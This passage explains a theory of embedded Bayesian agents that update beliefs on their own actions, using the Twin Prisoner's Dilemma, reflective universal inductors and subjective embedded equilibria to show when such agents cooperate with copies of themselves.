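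The main change is in how the agent learns. An ordinary Bayesian agent updates its beliefs about the environment only when it receives a percept. This agent also updates them when it acts. If $w(\lambda\mid h)$ is its belief in universe $\lambda$ after history $h$, then after action $a$ it becomes

$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},$$

where $\rho(a\mid h)$ is the probability that the agent had given to its own action. Universes that made the action likely gain weight, and the agent's predictions about other things can shift with them.

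Meulemans and colleagues use the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma as an example. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. Whatever the other agent does, defecting earns 1 more, so standard game theory recommends defecting. But if the other agent is an exact copy, both will make the same choice, so each earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

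The argument also works with imperfect copies. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.8 to universes in which both agents run the same program, divided equally between a program that cooperates and one that defects. It assigns the remaining 0.2 to universes in which the agents choose independently by tossing coins. If it cooperates, it expects the other agent to cooperate with probability 0.9.

| What the agent believes about the other | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns |
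|---|---|---|
| Chooses independently, by coin toss | 1 | 2 |
| Runs the same program with probability 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Is an exact copy | 2 | 1 |

With these payoffs, cooperation is better when the agents are more than 75 per cent likely to make the same choice.

Meulemans and colleagues measure the resemblance by how much the agent's policy reveals about its environment. They prove that if this measure is zero for every universe on the list, the embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one. So in their theory, embedding changes behaviour only if the agent thinks its policy and its surroundings have something in common.

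Agents may be alike because they come from the same base model or have found the same solution to a similar task. A universe in which two agents share a program also has a shorter description than one in which their programs differ, so an agent that prefers simple hypotheses, as AIXI does, will expect some resemblance between itself and other agents. Averaged over its own prior, it predicts at least as well as an agent that treats itself and its surroundings as unrelated, but it may learn more slowly in a particular universe where the agents differ.

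For the agent's predictions to converge to the truth, its list of candidate universes must include the true one, which contains the agent itself. This requirement is circular because adding a universe containing the agent's current policy changes the agent's beliefs, which may change its best policy, and the universe containing that new policy may be missing from the list. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem with reflective oracles, and also with their new construction, the reflective universal inductor, which can predict universes whose agents use the same inductor. They prove that such agents eventually predict themselves and each other correctly, and that their play approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs about how its actions relate to those of the others.

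The word "subjective" matters because the agent can hold false beliefs about actions it doesn't take. It must give every action a positive probability, which avoids dividing by zero, but convergence is guaranteed only for the actions it takes. If it always cooperates, experience may never correct a false belief about what would happen if it defected. Demski and Garrabrant pointed out the same weakness in the cosmic-ray example, where a little uncertainty lets the agent work out what would happen if it took another action, but its answer can still be wrong.

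The agent treats its action as evidence about what its twin will do, although the action doesn't cause the twin to do anything. This evidential reasoning has long been disputed, and a causal decision theorist would still defect. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential approach partly because it allows cooperation, and partly because current language models also predict actions and observations in a single sequence.

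In a deterministic universe, the agent's next action is already settled. Meulemans and colleagues say that their agents act as if their actions decided which universe they live in. For each possible action, the agent rules out the universes in which it would have done something else, then picks the action that leaves the most rewarding ones. To find the best long-run policy, it ignores its predictions of its own actions and evaluates every possible policy using its predictions of the percepts. An ordinary agent whose only hypothesis was those percept predictions would make the same choices. The agent starts with a single universe that includes itself, but it separates itself from its environment again to choose an action.
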